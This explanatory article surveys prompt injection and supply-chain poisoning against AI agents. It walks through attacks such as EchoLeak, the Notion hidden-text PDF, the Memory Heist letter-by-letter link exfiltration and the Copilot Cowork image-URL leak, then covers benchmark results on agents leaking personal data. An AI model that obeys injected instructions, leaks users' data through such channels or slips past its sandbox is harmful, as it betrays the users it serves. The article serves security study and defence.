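# Prompt Injection and Supply-Chain Poisoning: How AI Agents Are Made to Leak Personal Data or Buy Without Consent

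## What are prompt injection and supply-chain poisoning?

Prompt injection and supply-chain poisoning are two ways to attack an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software such as a browser or an email program. In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. In supply-chain poisoning, the attacker tampers with a component the agent depends on, such as a software package or an add-on tool. Either attack can make the agent misuse the access its user has given it, for example by sending the user's private data to a stranger or buying something the user didn't want.

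### How an agent chooses its next step

An AI assistant might have access to its owner's email, a web browser and a saved payment card. Suppose the owner asks it to find a conference's dates in the inbox and book a hotel nearby. The assistant's model can only produce text, so the developer supplies a list of tools and a format for requesting them. To search the inbox, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the values to use with it, called arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next step. The model then writes another call, perhaps to open a hotel site, and the loop repeats until the hotel is booked.

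*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of shopping agents, describes the loop in symbols. At step t the agent holds a history h_t = {x, o_1, a_1, …, o_t}, where x is the user's request, each o is something the agent observed, such as a web page, and each a is an action it took. The next action depends on the whole history: a_t = A(h_t). Only x comes from the user, and strangers wrote most of the rest. By the time the agent reaches the hotel's checkout page, the request may be one sentence among thousands. Wang and colleagues write that the agent has "no reliable mechanism" for treating the request as an instruction and the web page as data.

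Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark it as system instructions, a user's message, the model's own output or the result of a tool. They train the model to rank these sources, so that it treats a tool's result as information and never as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activations reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations which tag surrounded each word. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only from the effect of the tags. Then they ran it on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. For the passages where the model had reasoned to itself, the probe's result depended on the wording and hardly at all on the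 tags. It put the probability of the "reasoning" role at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags.

That is one conversation in one small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others, and it correlates with the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but when they reworded one family of hostile texts, keeping the argument and removing only its characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. That drop is hard to explain unless style itself confers authority.

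### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The problem got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a passage but instead followed a contrary instruction inside it. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointing out that companies were already building products by combining their own instructions with whatever a user typed. Within days, people were getting a recruitment company's Twitter bot to repeat gibberish.

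In those cases the attacker was talking to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as direct prompt injection, in which the system's main user adds text that overrides higher-trust instructions, such as those of the application's designer. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker need not be the user. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves text where an application that fetches web pages or reads email is likely to pick it up, and needs no access to the victim's account or device. They demonstrated this on the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text hidden from human visitors to a page still steered the model reading the page. Their list of likely consequences already included data theft and fraud, although few assistants at the time could do much beyond producing text.

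Greshake and colleagues describe a case that blurs the line between direct and indirect injection. A user copies a snippet from a hostile website and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware that it contains extra text. The injection is direct because the user enters the text, but the user is also the victim. For anyone worried about leaks or unwanted purchases, the text's author matters more than the person who pasted it.

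Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak tries to get a model past its own safety limits, usually so that it will produce forbidden content for the person typing. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of posts, reserves the term "injection" for attacks on applications that combine trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters in practice because a filter trained on jailbreaks looks for requests that would be objectionable from anybody, whereas an injected request can be for an ordinary task, such as forwarding an email or booking a room, and be objectionable only because of who made it. Usage still varies, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection if it works by imitating a higher-ranking source.

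### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it. Programmers reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with separate inputs for instructions and data. One GPT-3 model already had both inputs, but text in the data input could still take over the model. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that separating the two looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,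 on the current architecture.

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025 the agency's technical director for platforms research, David C, called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because it leads security staff to expect the same kind of fix. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Tags, special training and attack detectors all try to add a distinction between commands and data that the underlying technology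 lacks.

David C prefers another term from computer security, "confused deputy", which means a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that designers should therefore assume some attacks will succeed and limit what the model can do, and that they should perhaps not use a language model at all if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

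This argument seems right about the remedy but less so about the cause. Both flaws do come from mixing trusted and untrusted text in one channel, and NIST still draws the parallel on that basis. The argument rules out treating prompt injection as a vulnerability that is either present or fixed, but it doesn't show that training cannot make successful injections rare.

### Poisoned components

An agent also depends on software and data that its user never sees. As NIST observes, AI is software, so it inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, and it adds dependencies of its own, such as training data, models from other developers and plugins. The hotel-booking assistant needs a model, a harness and the open-source packages that the harness loads. Many of its tools may come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through an open standard called the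 Model Context Protocol. It may also have agent skills, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines as packages of lasting natural-language instructions, sometimes with scripts or other files attached.

Each of these has an author, a place where people download it and, usually, ongoing updates. An attacker can publish a malicious component or tamper with one that people already trust. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing updates as well as new capabilities, and keeping a bill of materials for each agent, which records the software behind it and where that software came from.

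A poisoned component has to deceive the model if the poison is text, but not if it is code. Poisoned code runs on the user's machine or the tool maker's server and can steal data without the model's involvement in the theft. In 2025, for example, an email tool called postmark-mcp, an MCP server, secretly copied outgoing messages to its author. The model had only made a legitimate request to send an email, so even flawless judgement on its part would not have prevented the leak.

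Poisoned text works only by deceiving the model. A model chooses among tools by reading their names and descriptions, so an attacker can hide instructions there, a technique called tool poisoning. An attacker can also hide them in the instructions of a skill. Both attacks are supply-chain poisoning and prompt injection at once, because the attacker uses a component to deliver text that succeeds or fails like any other injection. A single skill can contain both poisoned text and poisoned code. Training a model to resist hostile instructions may help against the text but does nothing about the code, so users have to rely on inspecting components or limiting what they can access.

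### The lethal trifecta, and why a purchase needs less

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for whether an attacker can use injected text to steal data from an agent. The agent is vulnerable if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and is able to send information to the outside. An email account can supply all three, since the inbox is private, anybody can write to it, and the agent can send replies. The exfiltration channel, or route by which data leaves, is often less obvious. Loading an image from a website can send data to whoever runs the site, and so can a link that the user clicks.

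This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Willison lists incidents in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, and reports that vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. No vendor can do that for a user who connects one company's email tool to another's browser, and the Model Context Protocol encourages combining tools this way. The three-part test also covers only injected text. Poisoned code doesn't need untrusted content, only private data and a way to send it out.

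An unwanted purchase needs even less of the trifecta, because untrusted content and the power to pay are enough. Suppose the assistant reads a hotel review that a stranger wrote to steer it, then presses the button that charges the saved card. The attacker has not seen the inbox or the card number, and no data has to be sent back. The payment goes through the hotel's own checkout.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta's last part, communicating externally, to include changing anything. It says an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: untrusted inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Willison liked the rule but objected, in a note added to the collected posts, that untrusted input plus the ability to change things can do harm even when no private data is involved.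 Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security. On that reading, a payment account is sensitive, so an agent that can pay has two of the properties before it opens a web page. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because under either version an agent that reads strangers' text and can pay without a further check is exposed.

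### What counts as a leak, and what counts as consent

The personal data an agent handles can include names, addresses, messages, contacts, order history, payment details, account passwords, and facts such as age or income. An agent is often allowed to see this data, but Dong and colleagues stress that permission to see information is not permission to send it. For example, a postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a question to product support. A leak therefore occurs when data reaches a recipient, or serves a purpose, that the user has not authorised, even if the agent read it legitimately.

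Consent to a purchase can fail in three ways. The simplest is a purchase nobody requested. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can continue its work. The seller may be approved and the price within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. This example involves no attacker, so an unwanted purchase is not by itself evidence of an attack.

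A purchase also lacks consent if the user asked for something but the order's details, such as the quantity or delivery address, changed afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore list order tampering separately from induced purchases.

The user may also approve a purchase based on false information, because hostile text has shaped the summary the assistant shows them. A confirmation screen can catch an unrequested or altered order if the user reads it, which Meta concedes people may not do. It is much weaker against false information, since the screen may repeat it. Consent is also harder to judge in these cases, since advertising steers people too. Wang and colleagues note that a planted review may steer an agent to a product the user finds acceptable, with the harm falling on competing sellers. A workable test is whether the user would have refused had they known the truth about something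 such as the price or the seller's identity.

### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Nearly all experiments on these attacks measure both attack success rate (ASR) and utility. ASR is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. Neither means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but also a utility of zero.

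Alongside the attack success rate (ASR), Wang and colleagues record a task deviation rate, the share of attacked runs in which the user's task is materially disrupted. In some runs, the attack succeeds without any deviation. For example, the assistant books the right hotel but also gives away the user's address. A user who checks only that the booking went through would not notice the leak.

Two success rates are comparable only if the experimenters counted the same event. Dong and colleagues counted a disclosure when the model wrote protected data into a proposed tool call, although no data was sent. Ye and colleagues, in their test of a file-stealing attack, required the agent to upload the file to a remote server. A low success rate can also mislead, because an attacker can make many attempts with little effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker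 who makes a hundred of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, can learn from the failures.

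## How can a web page or email make an assistant give away personal data?

A leak usually has four stages. An attacker plants text where an assistant is likely to find it, the assistant reads the text during an ordinary task, the assistant gathers private data, and the data reaches the attacker. The user often triggers the second stage by asking for a summary or a search, and may see no sign of the other stages.

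An attacker can easily plant text in an email or a web page. Documents take more effort because someone on the user's side has to bring them in, but people often open files from outside. The text then has to reach the model's context. A browsing agent reads whatever page it opens. An office assistant more often relies on retrieval, in which software searches the user's mail and files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context. With retrieval, a hostile email has no effect until the software retrieves it in response to a question.

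The assistant already has the user's permissions, so gathering the data rarely involves breaking into anything. Sometimes the private data is already in the model's context, next to the hostile text, and the model only has to copy it. Otherwise, the model fetches it with further tool calls, which look just like the ones it makes for the user.

### How the data gets out

A tool that can only read the web can still send data if the model has some say in which address it opens. Each request includes the page's address, which can hold almost any text after the site's name. A search engine's results page, for example, usually has the search words in its address. Whoever runs the server can log every address that visitors request.

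The most direct way for data to leave is through links that the agent opens, and an assistant that couldn't open links would be little use for research or travel booking. Images are a less obvious route, because chat windows and email programs normally load them without waiting for a click. If the model writes an image address that contains private data, the user's own software sends the data to that address as soon as the answer appears on the screen. An ordinary link in the answer works the same way, except that the user has to click on it.

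Assistants can also leak data when they send messages and fill in forms, which people want them to do. An assistant can send a message straight to an attacker. Even a message to the user can leak data if it contains an image that the user's email program will fetch. An agent that books hotels has to type names, addresses and card details into pages it has never seen, and a hostile page can include fields for more data than the booking requires.

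Researchers staged all the leaks described below as tests. Such a test shows that a leak was possible, but not how often the attack would work on strangers or whether anyone was harmed. Researchers also tend to publish the attempt that worked and leave out the earlier failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the published demonstrations.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

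Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, stored files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak some of this material by sending a single email. Aim Labs describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). The leak could happen when the victim later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email, even if the victim never opened the email or clicked on anything. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email covering many of the subjects that employees ask about.

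Four safeguards stood in the way, and each failed for a different reason:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. The email never mentioned AI and read like a request to the employee, so the classifier passed it. Ravia thinks this is hard to repair, partly because good collections of real injections to train on are scarce.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only some of the ways to write a link. By using an image instead of a link, the researchers also removed the need for a click.
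- The browser would load images only from a list of approved servers. One of them ran a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on.
- Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer. The email contained a plausible reason not to cite it, and Copilot left it out.

Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including the chat history, the documents retrieved for the question, and the names of the user and the organisation. The context depended on what the employee had asked, so it held less than everything they could open. But the attacker didn't need to know what it held, because they used the email to request the most sensitive item, and the model (GPT-4 at the time) could identify it.

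Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Aim Labs disclosed the flaw privately in January, Microsoft had begun repairs by April, and in May it deployed a full fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that real attackers had used the flaw. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records. These scores rate how serious an attack would be, so a flaw can score highly even if no one has exploited it.

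Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker's injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, and consider earlier attacks largely theoretical. The product was real, but only researchers are known to have used the attack to steal data. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in EchoLeak, describing it as an extended variant of leaks already found in other products. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at hostile material or could extract only very limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

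### Notion: a PDF with invisible text

Notion, a workplace app for notes and databases, introduced autonomous agents with version 3.0 in September 2025. Willison noted that within a day, Abi Raghuram had published a way to make an agent leak a client list. The Decoder (2025) attributes the report to the company CodeIntegrity.

The attack began with a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained white text on a white background, written to resemble an internal work instruction. The user had to upload the file and ask the agent to summarize it. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then read the client list, put each company's name and annual revenue into a web address, and opened that address with Notion's built-in search tool. According to The Decoder, the tool can fetch outside pages as well as search for them.

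Notion's access controls could not have caught this, because they check whether a person's role allows them to open a record, and the agent was working for someone who was allowed to open the client list. The data in this case was commercial, but the same attack would have worked on any personal records the user could see. Notion's agents could also connect to services where outsiders can write, such as Gmail and GitHub, so the hostile text did not have to come from a PDF.

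Notion responded on 22 September with a security upgrade meant to counter instructions hidden in user inputs and uploaded files. Better detection can make attacks succeed less often, though EchoLeak had bypassed a detector that Microsoft built for the same purpose.

### The Memory Heist: a name spelled out in links

Anthropic had restricted which addresses its Claude chat assistant could open before anybody attacked it in this way. Claude's tool for opening web pages blocks any address that the model has made up. If a hostile page tells Claude to add the user's name to an address and visit it, ordinary software blocks the request, however persuasive the page is. Willison (2026) had admired this design.

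*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes a way around it. Ayush Paul, a developer, found that the obvious approach was blocked, but after further testing he learned that the tool accepted three kinds of address: those the user had typed, those in Claude's search results, and those linked from a page Claude had already opened. The third kind let Claude browse from page to page, but a site's owner decides what its pages link to. Paul built a site where every page had a link for each letter of the alphabet, so that Claude could spell out a word by following links in order, and the server's log recorded the word.

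Claude never composed an address, so it never broke the rule, but its choice of links revealed the information. Picking one link out of n can convey up to log₂ n bits, or about 4.75 bits for 27 links (26 letters and a hyphen). Paul's full name, ten characters with the hyphen, took ten requests, which could convey about 47 bits. Even a page with two links can extract the answer to a yes-or-no question, so limiting the number of links would only have slowed the leak.

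The attack still required Claude to do the spelling, and the model's caution slowed Paul down. Simple injections worked unreliably, and Claude treated a story about a loyalty scheme as suspicious. Paul succeeded with a site that posed as a coffee shop behind a security check, which supposedly admitted AI assistants if they identified their users. The site showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address would have seen nothing odd.

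The user only had to get Claude to visit the site, through a link they supplied or a search result. Claude then gave away the user's name, home city and employer, and nothing in the finished conversation looked unusual. Those three facts are much less than the "deepest, darkest secrets" in Paul's subtitle. Longer secrets could in principle have leaked the same way, one character at a time, if Claude had kept cooperating for long enough.

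Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

### Copilot Cowork: a message to oneself

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 account, with nearly all of the user's own access. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But the security company PromptArmor found that it sent messages to the user's own account without approval, and that users had no setting to change this. Willison (2026) publicised the finding on 26 May.

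PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how an assistant can leak a user's files by sending that user a message. The user uploads a skill found online, in which 5 of the 81 lines are hostile, and later asks for a review of the week's work. Cowork uses the skill, looks up recent files and gets pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone who has them download the files without logging in. Following the hostile lines, Cowork puts the links into the addresses of images in a Teams message to the user. When the user opens the message, Teams tries to load the images, which sends the links to the attacker's server.

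The test files contained personal and financial data. Cowork's activity log recorded that it had sent a message but didn't show the contents, even when the user expanded the entry.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. If the trials were independent, an attack with a true success rate of only 55% would still succeed five times out of five about 5% of the time, so the result shows that the attack was not a fluke but little more. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between two Claude models, then selected the stronger one, Opus 4.7, directly. The stronger model leaked more because it searched more thoroughly and also found every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions. Users can also schedule a weekly review to run automatically, and the attack then repeats with nobody watching.

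PromptArmor described this as a design risk, not a bug, and addressed its advice to customers' administrators, who can restrict what employees, and therefore Cowork, can access. They can also block file downloads, but then employees can't print those files or open them in Word or Excel, and few offices would accept that for all their documents.

A separate flaw in Cowork did get a conventional fix. Cowork runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no access to untrusted sites. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026) describes a skill whose code sent data out through a file-copying service outside the sandbox that had internet access. The user only had to run the skill, and pressing the stop button didn't end the attack. PromptArmor reported this on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed eight weeks later that it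 had mitigated the flaw.

### Why memory and connected accounts raise the stakes

In EchoLeak, the attacker could steal only what the user's question had brought into the context. Memory weakens that limit. Paul describes Claude's memory as a summary of the user, updated daily and added to every conversation, and a tool for searching all past conversations. The model therefore has a short profile of the user even when the question is about coffee shops, and it can look up the rest with the search tool. People discuss their work, health and relationships with assistants, and Paul points out that an attacker could use such a profile for blackmail, impersonation or answering security questions.

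Attackers can also write to an assistant's memory. In an April 2026 test, the security blog Embrace The Red gave Claude Opus 4.7 an image containing a puzzle and asked only for an analysis. The blog's post *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports that Claude noticed something suspicious but still saved four false facts about the user, including a job as an astronaut. These were harmless, but a saved entry can affect later conversations unrelated to the image.

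Connected accounts give an assistant more data and, usually, more exits. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*, an account of another attack on Claude, reports that an attacker can reach the conversation history and memory in a default session, and may also be able to read files and send messages when services are connected. Any source of hostile text can combine with any private store and any exit, so an assistant with two sources, three stores and two exits has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible routes. An email account can add one of each. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 routes to check, three times as many, though many won't work in practice.

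A leak through a connected account can also be hard for the victim to see. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent a crafted email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Deep Research then searched the inbox and sent out what it found. The researchers reported success in every repeated test. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software may have no trace of it. For leaks like this, a lack of user complaints is weak evidence that nobody has been attacked, and the vendor's logs are a better place to look.

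An attacker can also do without hostile text if other software can operate the assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found this problem in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that runs as a browser extension. Other extensions could fake a user's click and start one of its built-in tasks, which included reading Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had turned on the setting that lets the assistant act without asking, the task ran silently.

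### What the repairs changed

Anthropic's fix after the Memory Heist has a clear advantage over better detection because a page that deceives the model still can't make the web tool open a link that the tool's rules exclude. But the fix also prevents Claude from using that tool to click through a site on its own.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now also strips certain links and images out of incoming material, and that customers reportedly gained options to restrict its use of outside communications. A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search that together could expose emails, meeting details, files and one-time login codes. The victim had to click once on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which phishing filters were unlikely to flag. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical too, and The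 Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the company has mitigated it.

Several of these exits ran through a service that the vendor trusted. EchoLeak used a Teams server on Microsoft's approved list, and the code in the poisoned Cowork skill used Microsoft's file-copying service. Anthropic had the same problem in January 2026 with its agent Claude Cowork. By default, the agent could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's programming interface, where any customer can store files. Willison (2026) recounts that PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files there, to an account the attacker controlled. Approving a site lets an agent send data to everyone who can receive it through that site, which for a large cloud service is practically anyone.

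Closing an exit is still worthwhile because the vendor can check that it is closed, while nobody can list every way to phrase a hostile request. But the main repairs, with the possible exception of Notion's upgrade, left the model about as likely to follow such a request as before. An attacker who can still steer the model can look for another exit or do other damage. In September 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to summarise a web page. In up to 80% of his attempts, it ended up running an attacker's code on the user's machine, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed.

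## Which personal data do agents leak in controlled tests?

Researchers fill simulated accounts with invented data and run the same attack on many tasks and models. This lets them measure how often agents leak data and whether a password is as easy to steal as an address.

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Many of these studies use the same simulated environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It gives agents 97 ordinary user tasks in four settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own records, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, which the agent reads and changes with tools. Some records contain slots for the attacker's text. Each setting also has a list of attacker's goals, and every goal is paired with every user task in that setting. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 pairs, and the four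 settings together have 629 security cases.

After each run, a program checks the records to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to a second language model as judge, because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

In AgentDojo, an attack counts as successful only if it achieves the whole goal. One goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal information. The success rate against GPT-4o was 0%, although the agent often did one of the two, so an attack with a 0% success rate may still have leaked personal data.

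Attacks on the best agents of 2024 succeeded in less than 25% of cases, and rarely when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. This suggests the type of data matters, but Debenedetti and colleagues did not design their test to compare types.

### Passwords and other details at a simulated bank

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, made that comparison. AgentDojo's own data-theft goals covered only data from a source the attacker controlled, such as a security code sent by email. Alizadeh and colleagues went after anything the agent had seen while working for the user. They took the 16 banking tasks, such as paying a bill or updating an address, and planted a message that posed as the user and asked the agent to email certain details to an outsider. The demand had four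 versions:

- the account balance and address
- the balance and password
- the balance, password and address
- the password alone

That made 64 scenarios for each of six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 (70B) and Llama-4 (17B). The attack success rate was around 20% for most of them and 40% for Llama-4. For most models, the completion rate on the user's own tasks also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack.

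Success rates varied widely around the averages. When the demand left out the password, it succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama-4. When it asked for the password alone, it failed every time on every model except Llama-4. Sometimes a model refused to give the password but disclosed the balance in the same reply.

Asking for the password together with other details raised the success rate again, but much of that rise came from the other details, because Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any requested item leaked. They also reported how often the password itself leaked. When the attack asked for the password and the balance, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-4 leaked the password, in three and two of 16 runs (18.75% and 12.5%). When it also asked for the address, four of the six models leaked the password at least once, but GPT-3.5 Turbo no longer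 did. With only 16 runs per version, this reversal could easily be chance.

A follow-up test with more kinds of data gave similar results. The sensitive items included social security, passport and card numbers, and the ordinary items included dates of birth, occupations and email addresses. Models leaked more of the sensitive items when the demand also included ordinary ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the caution about passwords, though they did not test this. The caution may depend heavily on wording. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found that GPT-4o's leak rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on how the same demand was worded, and that calling the item a credential suppressed the leak. The banking test used one basic message with different items filled in, so its rates don't measure what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

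### Do tasks that resemble the attack leak more?

Because 16 tasks cover few of the things people ask a bank to do, Alizadeh and colleagues used language models to help write 32 more and ran all 48 on GPT-4o. In most of the nine task categories, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. They succeeded most often when the task involved looking up account information, managing profiles and logins, or handling security alerts, and less often when it involved transferring money.

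Their explanation is that an injected instruction works better when it resembles the user's request. An agent paying a bill has no reason to report the customer's address, so an instruction to do so stands out. An agent already retrieving and reporting account details only has to retrieve a few more and send them somewhere else. Other researchers had found the same effect, and it fits the evidence that models judge text more by how it reads than by where it came from.

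There are reasons to doubt this, however. Each category had only five to seven tasks, or 20 to 28 runs. Tasks that retrieve more personal data also give the agent more to leak, whether or not they resemble the attack. Summarising a customer's spending is also a retrieval task, but its category leaked comparatively little.

The scoring may also have contributed. In the pseudocode for the follow-up test, a value counts as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's output. If the 48-task test used the same rule, correctly telling a customer their balance could have counted as a leak, and this would have happened most often in the categories with the highest rates.

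### What four defences cost

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried four defences on GPT-4o. Delimiters mark the start and end of whatever a tool returns, and the model is told to ignore instructions between them. A detector, a small classifier, scans the same material and stops the run if it finds an injection. Prompt repetition repeats the user's request after every tool call. A tool filter makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data and removes the rest, so an agent asked for a card's expiry date has no way to send an email.

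| Defence | ASR, 16 tasks | Utility without attack, 16 tasks | ASR, 48 tasks | Utility without attack, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 87.5% | 11.4% | 81.2% |
| Delimiters | 7.0% | 78.8% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| Detector | 0% | 43.8% | 1.5% | 47.9% |
| Prompt repetition | 0% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 79.1% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 83.3% |

Delimiters did almost nothing to prevent the attacks. The detector stopped nearly every attack but also blocked about half of the user's legitimate tasks, which few customers would accept.

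The tool filter looks best on the larger set, where it nearly eliminated leaks without reducing utility. On the original 16 tasks, it reduced utility by more than a third. This is probably because many of the new tasks are single lookups, whereas several of the old ones tell the agent to read a file and act on it, so the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. Debenedetti and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness. They also found that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools required for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack, so a filter can't help in those cases.

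The utility figures for prompt repetition are hard to reconcile. The agent completed four of the 16 original tasks, or 25%. Even if it had completed all 32 new ones, its total would have been 36 out of 48, or 75%, which is below the reported 79.1%. The agent probably did better on the original tasks the second time. If results can shift that much between runs, the small differences in the table mean little.

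### Ordinary details in tool calls

Those six models are now old. Newer studies look more closely at the arguments of tool calls, which can leak personal data even when the task otherwise goes as the user intended.

Dong and colleagues gave agents a made-up customer profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to draft a product offer. In most sessions, the agent also read a memo claiming that the offer required these details. The researchers combined six levels of pressure, from no memo to a supposed override by a compliance manager, with four levels of privacy rule. They ran each combination once on each of five DeepSeek and Claude models, for 120 sessions.

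Half of the sessions leaked, and a leaking session gave away 3.25 of the four details on average. In 30 of the 120, though, the model had seen no privacy rule, so copying the profile broke no instruction it had been given. The more telling number is 40 leaks in the 90 sessions that did have a rule. Stricter rules helped:

| Privacy rule the model saw | Sessions that leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
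| Share as little data as possible | 60.0% |
| Do not send these four details unless authorised | 46.7% |
| The same ban, tied to purpose and recipient and overriding any memo | 26.7% |

Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models never leaked, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall rate, at 75%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. The researchers could extract a usable tool call from only 14 of Haiku's 24 responses and counted the other ten as no leak, which lowered its rate. Excluding those ten, Haiku leaked in 5 of 14 responses, or 36%. Each model faced each combination only once, always on the same task, so these results don't support a ranking of the models.

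The DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions and never described this as an exception to the rules. A monitor that only searched the agents' written explanations for such an admission would have missed all 26 sessions.

Agents overshare even when nobody is attacking them. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested three models on 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, with and without a privacy instruction. Under the default prompt, 81 to 88% of tool calls contained at least one piece of personal data that the task didn't need. The lowest rate, from GPT-4o with the privacy instruction, was still more than a third. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks without an attacker. None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe on all 12. The memo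 in Dong and colleagues' test therefore probably encouraged something models already tend to do.

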